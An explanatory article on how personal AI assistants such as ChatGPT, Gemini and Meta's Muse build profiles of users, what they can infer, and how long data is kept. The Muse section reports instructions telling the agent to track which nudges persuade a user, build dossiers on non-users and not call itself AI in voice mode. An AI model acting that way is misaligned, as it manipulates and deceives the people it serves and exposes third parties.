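# Personal AI assistants that keep a profile of their user: privacy, data retention and advertising

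## How a personal AI assistant builds a record of its user

A personal AI assistant is software, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person over months or years. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse. The first such chatbots began every conversation with no information about the user. Since 2024 their makers have added ways to carry information from one conversation to the next. In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI both released agents, which are assistants that keep working after the user closes the app and can read and act in the user's email, calendar and other accounts.

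*Memory* means information about a user that an assistant stores in one session and can use in later ones. A *profile* is everything a provider holds that describes a person and can affect how its systems treat that person, whether or not the person can see it. If an assistant stores the fact that a man is vegetarian, that fact is both a memory and part of his profile. A log of when he answers messages is also part of his profile if it affects when the assistant writes to him, even if no settings page displays it. A *connector* is a link that lets an assistant read or act in another account, such as email, calendar or shopping.

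### Fixed weights and stored text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and then freezes. The model uses these weights to compute a continuation of the text it is given. Every user shares the same weights, and they do not change when someone types "I'm vegetarian". The sentence affects later answers in that conversation only because the chat software sends the conversation so far back to the model with each new message. In a new chat, the sentence has no effect unless another program saved it and adds it to the model's input.

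Companies use the word "memory" for that other program and its store of text. This matters for privacy because a company can display, correct, copy or delete a stored sentence about one person, which sits in a file or database under that person's account. It cannot readily do the same with information a model learned in training, which is spread across billions of weights. Information from chats can also end up in the weights. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users control that setting separately from memory.

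### From saved facts to rewritten files

OpenAI's first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, kept a list of short facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post on how the feature has changed, the model wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The model writes an entry through a tool call, which is a command that other software carries out. In ChatGPT, a tool named "bio" adds, changes or removes entries, and later chats receive them as part of their input. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, compared this version to a notebook in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Anything the model didn't write down was lost, and old entries became outdated.

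Search over past conversations needs no list of facts. The software keeps the transcripts and, when a new message arrives, looks for old passages that bear on it. A common method turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The new message gets a vector too, and the software ranks the old passages by the cosine of the angle between them and the message,

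$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

where $q$ is the vector of the message and $d$ that of a passage. The few passages with the highest scores go into the model's input. OpenAI's help page does not specify the company's own method. It does explain that ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to improve the answer, and that there is no separate storage limit on what it can reference this way. So an offhand remark from last spring can come back although nothing ever marked it as worth saving.

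In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many conversations without needing a cue and keeps an updated description of the user. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. A stronger version went out to paying users in the United States in June 2026. By then OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, and it planned to bring the feature to them within weeks. Users can read and correct a summary page, but OpenAI describes that page as a high-level view. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the page does not list individually.

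In another design, used by agents, the record is a folder of text files. The agent runs on its own computer in the provider's cloud. At set intervals it starts up, reads whatever has arrived since the last run and rewrites the relevant files. Muse works this way. OpenAI used similar files, stored on the user's own machine, in an experimental feature for its coding tool Codex, and its *Chronicle* documentation explained how to open, edit or delete them. Users who know the folder exists can inspect it more easily than a database.

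All these designs involve a choice between a short summary, which is easy to add to every conversation but loses detail, and a full archive, which keeps the detail but is hard to search. Microsoft's *Memora*, a research system for agents that run over long periods, stores detailed content and uses a separate, lighter index to search it. If designs like this spread, providers will have less technical reason to discard detail.

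### What the model receives when a new chat opens

The software may add a lot of other text around a user's first message before sending it to the model. The types of text listed below come from OpenAI's help page, except for the provider's own instructions, which are a standard part of such systems. The order and examples are illustrative.

| Part of the input | Where it comes from | Invented example |
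|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The provider | Rules on tone, safety and the tools available |
| Custom instructions | The user, in settings | "Keep answers short." |
| Saved facts or a summary | Memory software, working from earlier chats | "Cooks without dairy. Has a son, Owen, aged nine." |
| Retrieved passages | Old chats, uploaded files or connected email | Two lines from an April chat about a camping stove |
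| The new message | The user, just now | "What should we pack for Saturday?" |

The model bases its answer on both the user's message and stored details about the user. A six-word request for a recipe may get a reply that mentions the user's stove and leaves out cheese, and the user may or may not remember having supplied either fact. OpenAI has partly addressed this with "memory sources", a control that shows some of the context behind a personalized answer, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May. According to OpenAI's help page, the sources shown may not include every factor that shaped a response. ChatGPT may also use stored details, such as a location or diet, to word a web search.

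Temporary chats do not create or update memories, and a user can start one without personalization. Even when memory is off, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. That context is part of the profile as defined above, but the memory settings do not control it.

### Where the information comes from

Information in a profile can be *disclosed* (the user said it), *observed* (the system recorded the user doing something) or *inferred* (the system concluded it from what the user said or did). Typed chat supplies mostly disclosed data, which can be very intimate. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* noted in August 2026 that people ask chatbots about health, money, work and relationships. Quartz's early coverage of ChatGPT's memory reported that it was on unless the user turned it off. OpenAI now makes an exception for its healthcare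 product and for regulated Enterprise workspaces, where the newer form of memory is off until an administrator makes it available.

Connected accounts can give an assistant years of material that the user never typed into it, often written by other people. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail once a user connects it. Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini use a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search activity. When Google introduced it in the United States in January 2026, it was off until the user chose to connect those services. Meta's Muse needs even wider access to do its work. SiliconANGLE listed email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among the accounts that Meta asks people to link. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, Meta promises that people choose which accounts to connect and how much access to give, such as whether the agent can only read their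 mail or also send it.

OpenAI's equivalent is a family of agents called Dots. Each one runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's cloud, with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch on September 29 in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A Dot carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, so it can use what a person mentions in one place when it acts in another. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Users still decide what to link, since the agents work across "the apps you choose to connect", according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Dots will soon have their own email addresses, and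 OpenAI is working on live help in meetings, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A person could then copy a Dot into an email conversation.

Records of screen and app use include activity unrelated to the assistant. OpenAI's Computer History, which appeared in the ChatGPT app for Macs in August 2026, builds a searchable timeline of what a person does in selected apps and websites. It replaced Chronicle, an experimental Codex feature that used screenshots. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* that the feature is off by default, that Pro, Business and Enterprise customers can use it, and that workplace administrators must allow it first. OpenAI later offered it to Business users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK on the same terms.

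The feature logs "interaction events" from the operating system and from the accessibility data that programs expose for aids such as screen readers. OpenAI says the feature does not capture the screen or sound. MacStories reported that Codex turns the event files into text memories on the user's machine, and that the software deletes the event files after 48 hours. When the user later asks a question that needs those memories, Codex sends their text to OpenAI as part of the request.

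Microsoft had tried something broader with Recall, a Windows feature that continuously takes screenshots and makes them searchable. Microsoft first announced that Recall would be on by default. After a heavy backlash, it delayed the feature to address security problems, according to Android Authority. When the company released Recall in April 2025, users had to opt in. The backlash may help explain why OpenAI made Computer History opt-in from the start, though OpenAI has not given that as its reason.

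Wearable microphones could collect the widest range of information, since they can pick up speech that nobody addressed to a computer. They are also the least established of these sources. Amazon agreed in July 2025 to buy Bee, which makes a wristband that transcribes its wearer's conversations, and Meta bought Limitless, which made a recording pendant, that December. Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses. When people use Meta AI, its older chatbot, through smart glasses, Meta already uses some of those interactions to personalize what they see.

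For individual users, then, most sources beyond typed chat are off by default. This protects people who never change the settings, but it does less for those who want to use the agent's main functions, which depend on these connections. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, expects requests for personal information to grow with use. She told Axios that the more a system knows about a person, the easier it becomes to ask for further private details "in a way that feels natural".

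### Two thousand memories from real accounts

According to the best evidence so far, very little of what an assistant saves about its users is saved at their request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) used data that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and then donated. The users came from Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days, so the sample leans towards regular users. Of the 80, 62.5% were in Europe and about a third were in the United States.

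The researchers searched the exported files for each time the bio tool reported a memory update, then matched the update to the user's preceding message. This gave 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. The conversations containing these entries had 22,971 user messages, about one in eleven of which led to a memory.

The team checked the user's message for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" to see who had started each entry. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request. The study counted the other 96% as memories that the system created on its own, which is its main figure. The keyword search misses requests in other wordings and may miss some in other languages, which matters in a largely European sample. But even if it caught only one real request in five, the true number would be about 420, and the system would still have created roughly four in five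 entries unasked. OpenAI's rules allow this kind of saving when the details are useful.

The 28% figure, which describes the entries' content, is less certain. Dash and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every entry. It marked 575 entries, or 28%, as containing personal data, and 151, or 7%, as containing "special category" data, such as health, religion, politics and sexuality. Health was by far the most common category. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, and the model's labels matched theirs 73% of the time on average. The GDPR also counts *any* information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover nearly everything in a named account. The 28% is therefore better read as the share of entries in which the model found a revealing detail, such as a name, an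 address or a fact about someone's finances.

Of the 65 people with memories, 59 had at least one entry with personal data and 35 had at least one in a special category. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless a user asks. If GPT-4o's labels are right, this training often failed. The study found 151 special-category entries but only 84 explicit requests of any kind, so at least 67 of the sensitive entries had no detected request behind them.

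About half of all entries (52%) recorded something psychological, most often a desire. One noted a user's fear of failure over major career decisions. Most entries (84%) followed directly from what the person had written, though this figure does not measure how accurate an assistant is when it goes beyond the user's words. The count covers only the facts saved by the bio tool, not the background summaries that have since become OpenAI's main design.

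### Meta's Muse

Muse is the best-documented agent that keeps files on its user around the clock. Meta released it on September 8, 2026 to adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) also cites an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".

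Meta's instructions for its AI agent Muse show how it builds a record of its user. The instructions are in files and session logs that users can open through a file browser, and the magazine Time analysed them for its article *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and about the people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. A contact's page can record how the contact and the user met, what interests they share, what they have quarrelled about, and the "tensions and alliances" within their group. Many of these contacts have never used Muse. Each night, the agent also analyses the day's conversations with its user.

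Meta also instructs Muse to infer users' goals, including ones they "have not said out loud", and to note which prompts get results, as in "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Muse should "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. Meta tells it "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone", and forbids it from referring to itself as AI in voice mode.

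Some of what an agent learns is shared beyond its own machine. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud, and Meta promised in its announcement that no one else's agent can reach it. Yet the instructions describe agents on many machines that "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive. Agents must first remove names and other identifying details. A Meta spokesperson told Time that the company uses these de-identified lessons to improve the product overall and does not pass them directly from one machine to another. Both accounts can be true if the lessons go through Meta. In that case, generalisations about how people respond still leave each machine, even though other agents cannot reach it.

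Meta did not dispute Time's findings. Its spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters to people, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful. The spokesperson added that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things, though Time noted that this may leave the original message in place. Meta says Muse does not share conversations, or the data on a person's machine, with the company's ad systems. That promise covers only Muse, and Meta's privacy policy lets it use interactions with Meta AI to personalize ads. Meta has also announced a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. It is due by the end of 2026 and was not yet available when Time published on October 6.

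Time read Meta's instructions but did not examine a sample of users' dossiers. It therefore can't be known from the instructions how full or accurate the resulting pages are for an ordinary user, and the line about nudges after 10 PM is an example from a prompt that may not describe a real person. The instructions are still very strong evidence of what Meta designed the agent to write, and anyone with an account can check them. David Singleton of Meta's AI division has written that the company wants users to be able to see these files.

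### One week in an invented record

Denise, an invented office manager in Ohio, uses an assistant that combines the features above. On Monday she asks for a week of dinners without dairy because her nine-year-old, Owen, has a milk allergy. The assistant saves the allergy and Owen's age without being asked. On Tuesday she connects her email to track a late parcel. Within hours the assistant has read through the inbox and started pages on her sister Carol, her landlord and Owen's teacher.

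On Wednesday, Denise turns on her assistant's activity record because she keeps losing a spreadsheet. The assistant finds the spreadsheet, but it also logs the forty minutes she spends on a rental site over lunch. On Thursday, she asks for help with a message to Carol, who owes her $600, and the assistant adds the debt to its page on Carol. In its review that night, the assistant connects the rental site visit with an email from Denise's landlord about a rent increase. Although Denise has not mentioned moving to anyone, the assistant adds a goal: "May want to move before the lease ends in March."

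The agent sends Denise a listing at 8 a.m. on Friday, and she ignores it. It sends another at 9:30 p.m. and she answers within two minutes, so the agent saves a note about timing to a file. On Saturday she opens a new chat and asks what she and Owen should do tomorrow. The software adds the allergy, Owen's age and the possible move to her question, but leaves out Carol as irrelevant. The reply, which delights Denise, suggests a park with a dairy-free ice cream stand, two streets from a flat that is open for viewing. When she checks her memory summary on Sunday, it includes the cooking and the parcel, but the note on when she answers messages is in a file she has never opened.

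### What memory does for the user

Denise's pleasure is reasonable, and it helps explain why people connect their accounts. The most obvious benefit is that they don't have to repeat themselves. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general guide to compatible parts and leaves the checking to the user. With memory, it starts from the camera, housing and flashes the person has mentioned before, names a suitable trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both kinds of flash. In a second example, about a few free days in Singapore, the version with memory plans around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and a firm need for air conditioning.

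Besides publishing favorable examples, OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory more systematically. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as circumstances change from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and they measure whether the model uses stored information correctly, not how much users benefit. The 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests, which is a real problem for someone who relies on it to keep an allergen out of dinner.

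Agents that remember their users can offer help that a chatbot without memory cannot. OpenAI describes a Dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta describes Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Not everyone wants this, as Axios pointed out, and those who do not can use temporary chats.

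These benefits need different amounts of data. The photographer's answer needs only a few product names, all supplied by the photographer. The refund needs continuing access to a person's purchase records. An assistant that offers help before anyone asks must also work out what its user wants by drawing conclusions the user never stated.

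## What an assistant can infer that the user never said

Denise's assistant concluded from a visit to a rental site and an email about her rent that she might want to move. Meta instructs Muse to look for unstated goals in much the same way. Such conclusions can harm the person they describe whether they are right or wrong.

### Disclosed, observed and inferred data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also distinguishes between disclosed, observed and inferred data, according to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on targeting of social media users*. In practice, the three are hard to tell apart.

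*Questions about the guidelines on the targeting of social media users*, a reply to the Board's consultation, describes an 18-year-old who tells a social network his age and that he lives in Barcelona, then sees an ad for the city's university. It asks whether this counts as targeting by inference. A workable test is whether a conclusion about the user could be false even if the record of what he said and did is correct. This user disclosed his age and city, but the conclusion that he is about to choose a university is an inference, because he may already have a job.

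The same test helps when someone asks a question for a friend. Suppose a man asks which painkillers are safe in early pregnancy because a friend wants to know. "Asked about painkillers in pregnancy" correctly records what he typed, but "His partner is pregnant" is a wrong inference. Pasted text causes similar mistakes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes one participant who pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the software took a detail in it to be a fact about the applicant.

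When a user writes late at night, the message timestamps are observed data, and "usually writes between 1 and 3 a.m." is a summary of them. "Sleeps badly", "works nights" and "is a teenager" are inferences, and the timestamps are consistent with all three. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, ChatGPT already estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 partly from the times of day when the person is active, along with usage patterns, the age of the account and the user's stated age. It may also use the general topics the person talks about.

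Dash and colleagues found that most of the memories ChatGPT saves stay close to what users wrote. But an assistant can infer many other things from the same messages, whether or not the provider stores those inferences.

### How a language model gets from text to a trait

During training, a language model learns which words tend to occur together. Much of its training text comes from people who also mention where they live, how old they are or what they do, so the model learns links between these traits and how people write. When it is given a person's messages and asked to name the writer's city, it uses those links to compute a likely answer. Older methods needed labelled examples and a separately trained program for each trait, whereas a general-purpose model needs only a new instruction.

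*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commenter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, but OpenAI's GPT-4 answered Melbourne because drivers there make this unusual turn from the far side of the road.

Monteiro and colleagues split the process into two steps so that users could check it. Their software first extracts facts from a person's messages, then draws conclusions from the facts and gives each conclusion a confidence score. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions waking with a fever again and offers to send a client some work that night. The software infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill, although she never said so.

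### Accuracy on Reddit comments and real chat logs

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of what language models can infer about writers. They took 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums likely to contain personal details. The researchers read the profiles and labelled up to eight traits in each. They gave the comments to nine models and compared the models' guesses with the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of.

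GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), and least accurate on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast. After a commercial tool had removed places, names, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still identified location correctly 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

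GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy applies only to traits that careful human readers had already found in the Reddit profiles, and the "correct" answers were those readers' judgements. The study showed that a cheap automatic process could nearly match a person who spends time on one profile.

An assistant can also steer a conversation towards personal details by asking questions, which a reader of old comments can't do. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and its users, who were told not to reveal their location, age or sex. Over 224 runs, the chatbot guessed 59.2% of these details correctly.

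*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tests whether a language model can infer users' demographics from real chat histories. The researchers collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to remove messages in which users stated their own demographics, such as "As a single mother". The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, and the researchers checked its guesses against the users' own survey answers.

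They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the group that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect. The accuracies below are calculated from the study's recall figures for each group, and the middle column shows why the accuracies need a comparison.

| Trait | Accuracy if every guess is the most common answer | Model's accuracy | Model's F1 |
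|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% | 0.86 |
| Gender | 66% | 76% | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% | 0.51 |

The model predicted country well, partly because people from these four countries who write in Portuguese are almost certainly Brazilian. The filter also targeted users' statements about themselves, so it could have missed passing mentions of a city or currency. The gains on gender and age were much smaller. For at least half the users whose gender or country the model got right, it reached the correct answer within the first 5% of their messages and did not change it afterwards. Inferring age correctly usually took far longer.

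Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's written explanations and found four stereotypes that matched the pattern of its errors. The model took technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of a young person. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

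For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers could compare ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube records. Chats were best for inferring age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Voting preference was hard to infer from any of the three, with a top score of 0.52. An assistant connected to a person's search and video history, as Gemini can be, could use whichever source works best for each trait.

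Personality is even harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained classifiers to sort people into three groups on each trait. The classifiers beat chance only in some cases. On conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% better than the baseline in relative terms. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61% and that results improved with longer histories. The researchers considered the risk to any one person small and the risk of mass manipulation larger. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three general-purpose models on 555 interviews about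 recent emotional and social experiences and also found clear limits.

These experiments all used models far less capable than those behind the leading assistants of late 2026. Newer models would probably infer more about users, although Zaman and Garimella note that a commercial model might refuse the task. But a better model still cannot infer a trait when the conversation contains no evidence of it, and many inferences about rare traits will be wrong even when the evidence is good.

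### Three clues and a rare condition

As a made-up example, suppose 2% of an assistant's users are pregnant and the provider looks for three clues to pregnancy in users' chats. A clue's *likelihood ratio* is the share of pregnant users who show it divided by the share of other users who do.

| Clue | Pregnant users | Other users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which cheeses are safe to eat | 40% | 10% | 4 |
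| Asks for alcohol-free wine | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Asks about nausea | 50% | 10% | 5 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a user is pregnant once the clues are known. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. With $H$ for "pregnant" and $E$ for the evidence,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

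The starting odds are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply to $4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$, so the odds become 60 to 49 and the probability is $60/109$, or about 55%. The probability is 7.5% after the first clue and about 20% after the second.

Counting people gives the same result. Of 100,000 users, 2,000 are pregnant, and 120 of them show all three clues ($2{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5$). Of the other 98,000, 98 also show all three ($98{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$). If the provider flags everyone with all three clues, it flags 218 people and is wrong about 98 of them, or 45%. It also misses 1,880 of the 2,000 pregnant users.

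Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent within each group. Among pregnant users, for instance, those who ask about cheese must be no more likely than the rest to ask about wine. Real clues often have a common cause. Suppose that everyone who asks about alcohol-free wine also asks about cheese, because both questions come up while planning the same dinner. The cheese question then adds nothing to the wine question, so together they have a ratio of 3, not 12, and all three clues have a ratio of 15. The true probability of pregnancy is $15/64$, or 23%, but a program that multiplied all three ratios would report 55%. The provider would now flag 1,280 people, of whom 980 are not pregnant.

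Dependence between the questions can also make the evidence stronger. If only 0.25% of users who aren't pregnant ask about both cheese and wine, instead of the expected 1%, the probability of pregnancy rises to 83%.

Chat histories are full of linked clues. A single programming project can produce hundreds of technical messages, which together count as one piece of evidence about the person. A language model does not normally calculate how much weight linked clues should get, and inferences it labels "78% confident" are not guaranteed to be right 78% of the time. Someone has to check such scores against people whose traits are known.

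### The UC Davis audit of browser assistants

The experiments above measured what a model can infer when researchers ask it to. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) instead audited ten popular AI assistants available as Chrome browser extensions. The team, led from the University of California, Davis, recorded the extensions' internet traffic and tested whether each one built a profile of its user.

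The researchers invented a rich man in southern California, born in 1989, who likes equestrian sports. In the search test, they typed queries containing these details, such as "I live in Beverly Hills", and then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions such as "Do I live in Southern California?" In two other tests, they visited ten web pages chosen to hint at the same five attributes. They only browsed the pages in one test, and also had the assistant summarise them in the other. In a control test, they asked the questions without giving any information first. They ran each test three times and took the majority answer. The table shows the attributes for which each assistant answered yes.

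| Assistant | Search | Browsing | Summaries | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Google | All five | None | None | None |
| Copilot | All five | None | Location, interests | None |
| Monica | All five | Age, interests | Age, interests | Age, interests |
| Sider | All five | Age, interests | Location, interests | Age, interests |
| Harpa | All five | None | None | None |
| Merlin | All five | Interests | Interests | None |
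| MaxAI | All except gender | Age, interests | None | None |
| Wiseone | All except gender | None | None | None |
| Perplexity | None | None | None | None |
| TinaMind | None | None | None | None |

The first four assistants in the table also used the information when the researchers opened a new tab, which suggests that they kept a profile beyond the current page. Harpa did not use the information in the new tab. The "Copilot" in this audit was an extension with about 30,000 installations, not the assistant built into Windows.

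The audit's search results mostly show recall, although people have cited the audit as proof that AI assistants infer age, gender and income. The test queries stated or directly implied each attribute; the one about wealth mentioned a $100 million mansion and a private jet. The tests with web pages come closer to testing inference, but they produced much less evidence of it. No assistant answered yes on gender or wealth after browsing or summaries. Monica and Sider also answered yes on age and interests in the control test, when they had no information, so their other positive answers on those two attributes are weak evidence. That leaves a handful of possible cases of inference, such as MaxAI on age and interests after browsing.

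The traffic records are stronger evidence. When the researchers asked for a summary of a private page, several extensions sent the page's content to their own servers, including medical records from a university health portal. Merlin also collected a Social Security number typed into a tax form. The products may have changed since the audit, but such data would support many of the inferences that the 2025 assistants did not make.

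### Harm from true and false inferences

A person can willingly share every piece of information an assistant uses and still have good reason to object to what it infers. Under the theory of *contextual integrity*, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A woman who asks for a recipe without soft cheese has agreed to the assistant using her words to find a recipe, but not to it recording that she is pregnant. To keep the pregnancy private, she would have needed to know which questions would reveal it.

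People are poor at judging what a language model can infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked which of eight traits a model could infer from each. Participants did only a little better than chance. When the researchers revealed the trait and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded in 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common method and the least effective. The texts were artificial online comments, so people may do better with their own messages, but the result makes it hard to argue that someone who shares a text has accepted whatever can be inferred from it.

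Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate 215 conclusions that the team's software had drawn about them from their chat histories. The participants picked half of the conclusions, and the other half were those the software scored as most sensitive. Most people were more curious than upset, and average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort averaged 3.2 for conclusions that were intrusive but expected, and 1.7 for those that were intrusive and surprising. Participants considered 166 of the conclusions accurate, but judged 23 of those not worth the system knowing. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

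Not every inference about something a person left unsaid invades their privacy. A colleague who notices a woman refusing wine may guess that she is pregnant, and few would call the guess a violation. The mostly relaxed reactions in Monteiro's study also support this view. But the colleague sees one part of her life and usually forgets most of it. An assistant can combine work, health and family matters over years, and Staab and colleagues showed that the reading costs almost nothing. If the colleague had gone through two years of her messages to reach the same guess, she would have reason to object, even if she had sent every message willingly.

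Whether people accept an inference also depends on who makes it. A doctor should notice signs of pregnancy, but an employer should not look for them. Similarly, participants in Monteiro's study rated their comfort at an average of 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside apps acted on it. An ad based on an inference can also reveal it to anyone who sees the user's screen.

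A false inference can harm a person even though it reveals no secret, because companies act on what they believe about people. If a provider wrongly marks a woman as pregnant, "misrepresentation" may be a better name for the wrong than "loss of privacy". OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult whom the system takes for a minor may be moved to the teenage version and must verify their age to leave it. To correct the false guess, the adult has to hand over true information that they would otherwise have kept private.

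False conclusions also make people uncomfortable more often. In Monteiro's study, participants rated about 34 of the 215 conclusions as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of those. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 accurate ones. One woman objected that the software had inferred a habit from a single request, and she wanted to reply that it was wrong.

Correcting the inference would have solved that woman's problem, but it does not help someone whose secret the system has guessed correctly. That person needs a limit on who can use the conclusion, or needs the provider not to draw it at all. In the pregnancy example, the three clues correctly identify 120 pregnant people, mislabel 98 others as pregnant and miss 1,880 who are. A provider with better evidence could mislabel fewer people, but it would also expose more of those 1,880.

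## How long the data is kept and what deletion removes

A provider's conclusion about a person, right or wrong, can affect that person for as long as a copy of it exists. *Retention* is how long a provider keeps each copy of the data. Pressing "delete" removes some copies within days, but others can last for years.

### Where one fact can survive

Denise's message about Owen's milk allergy is in the chat transcript. The assistant also saved the allergy as a memory, and a background process may have added it to a summary of the household. If the software searches old conversations, its index may hold another copy of the passage next to the vector. A shopping list the assistant saved as a file could also mention the allergy. The assistant could use any of these copies in a later answer, so Denise would have to delete all of them to keep the allergy from coming up again.

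The provider keeps other copies for its own use, and Denise can't see them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, automatically checks for conversations that break its rules. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, it keeps a flagged conversation for up to two years and the scores from its safety systems for up to seven. If Anthropic keeps both for the maximum time, a person's score outlasts the conversation by five years, during which the company can't check whether the score was fair.

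Companies also have people read samples of chats. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for contractors, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful and suggest better ones. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewed chats are kept for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before contractors see them, and says this is why deletion does not remove them. Disconnecting a chat may not hide the user's identity very well, since a reviewer can still read any name the user typed. Zaman and Garimella could often infer a person's country and gender even after removing statements of either from the chats.

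OpenAI's backups may keep a file saved in an organisation's ChatGPT workspace for up to 30 days after the file is no longer active.

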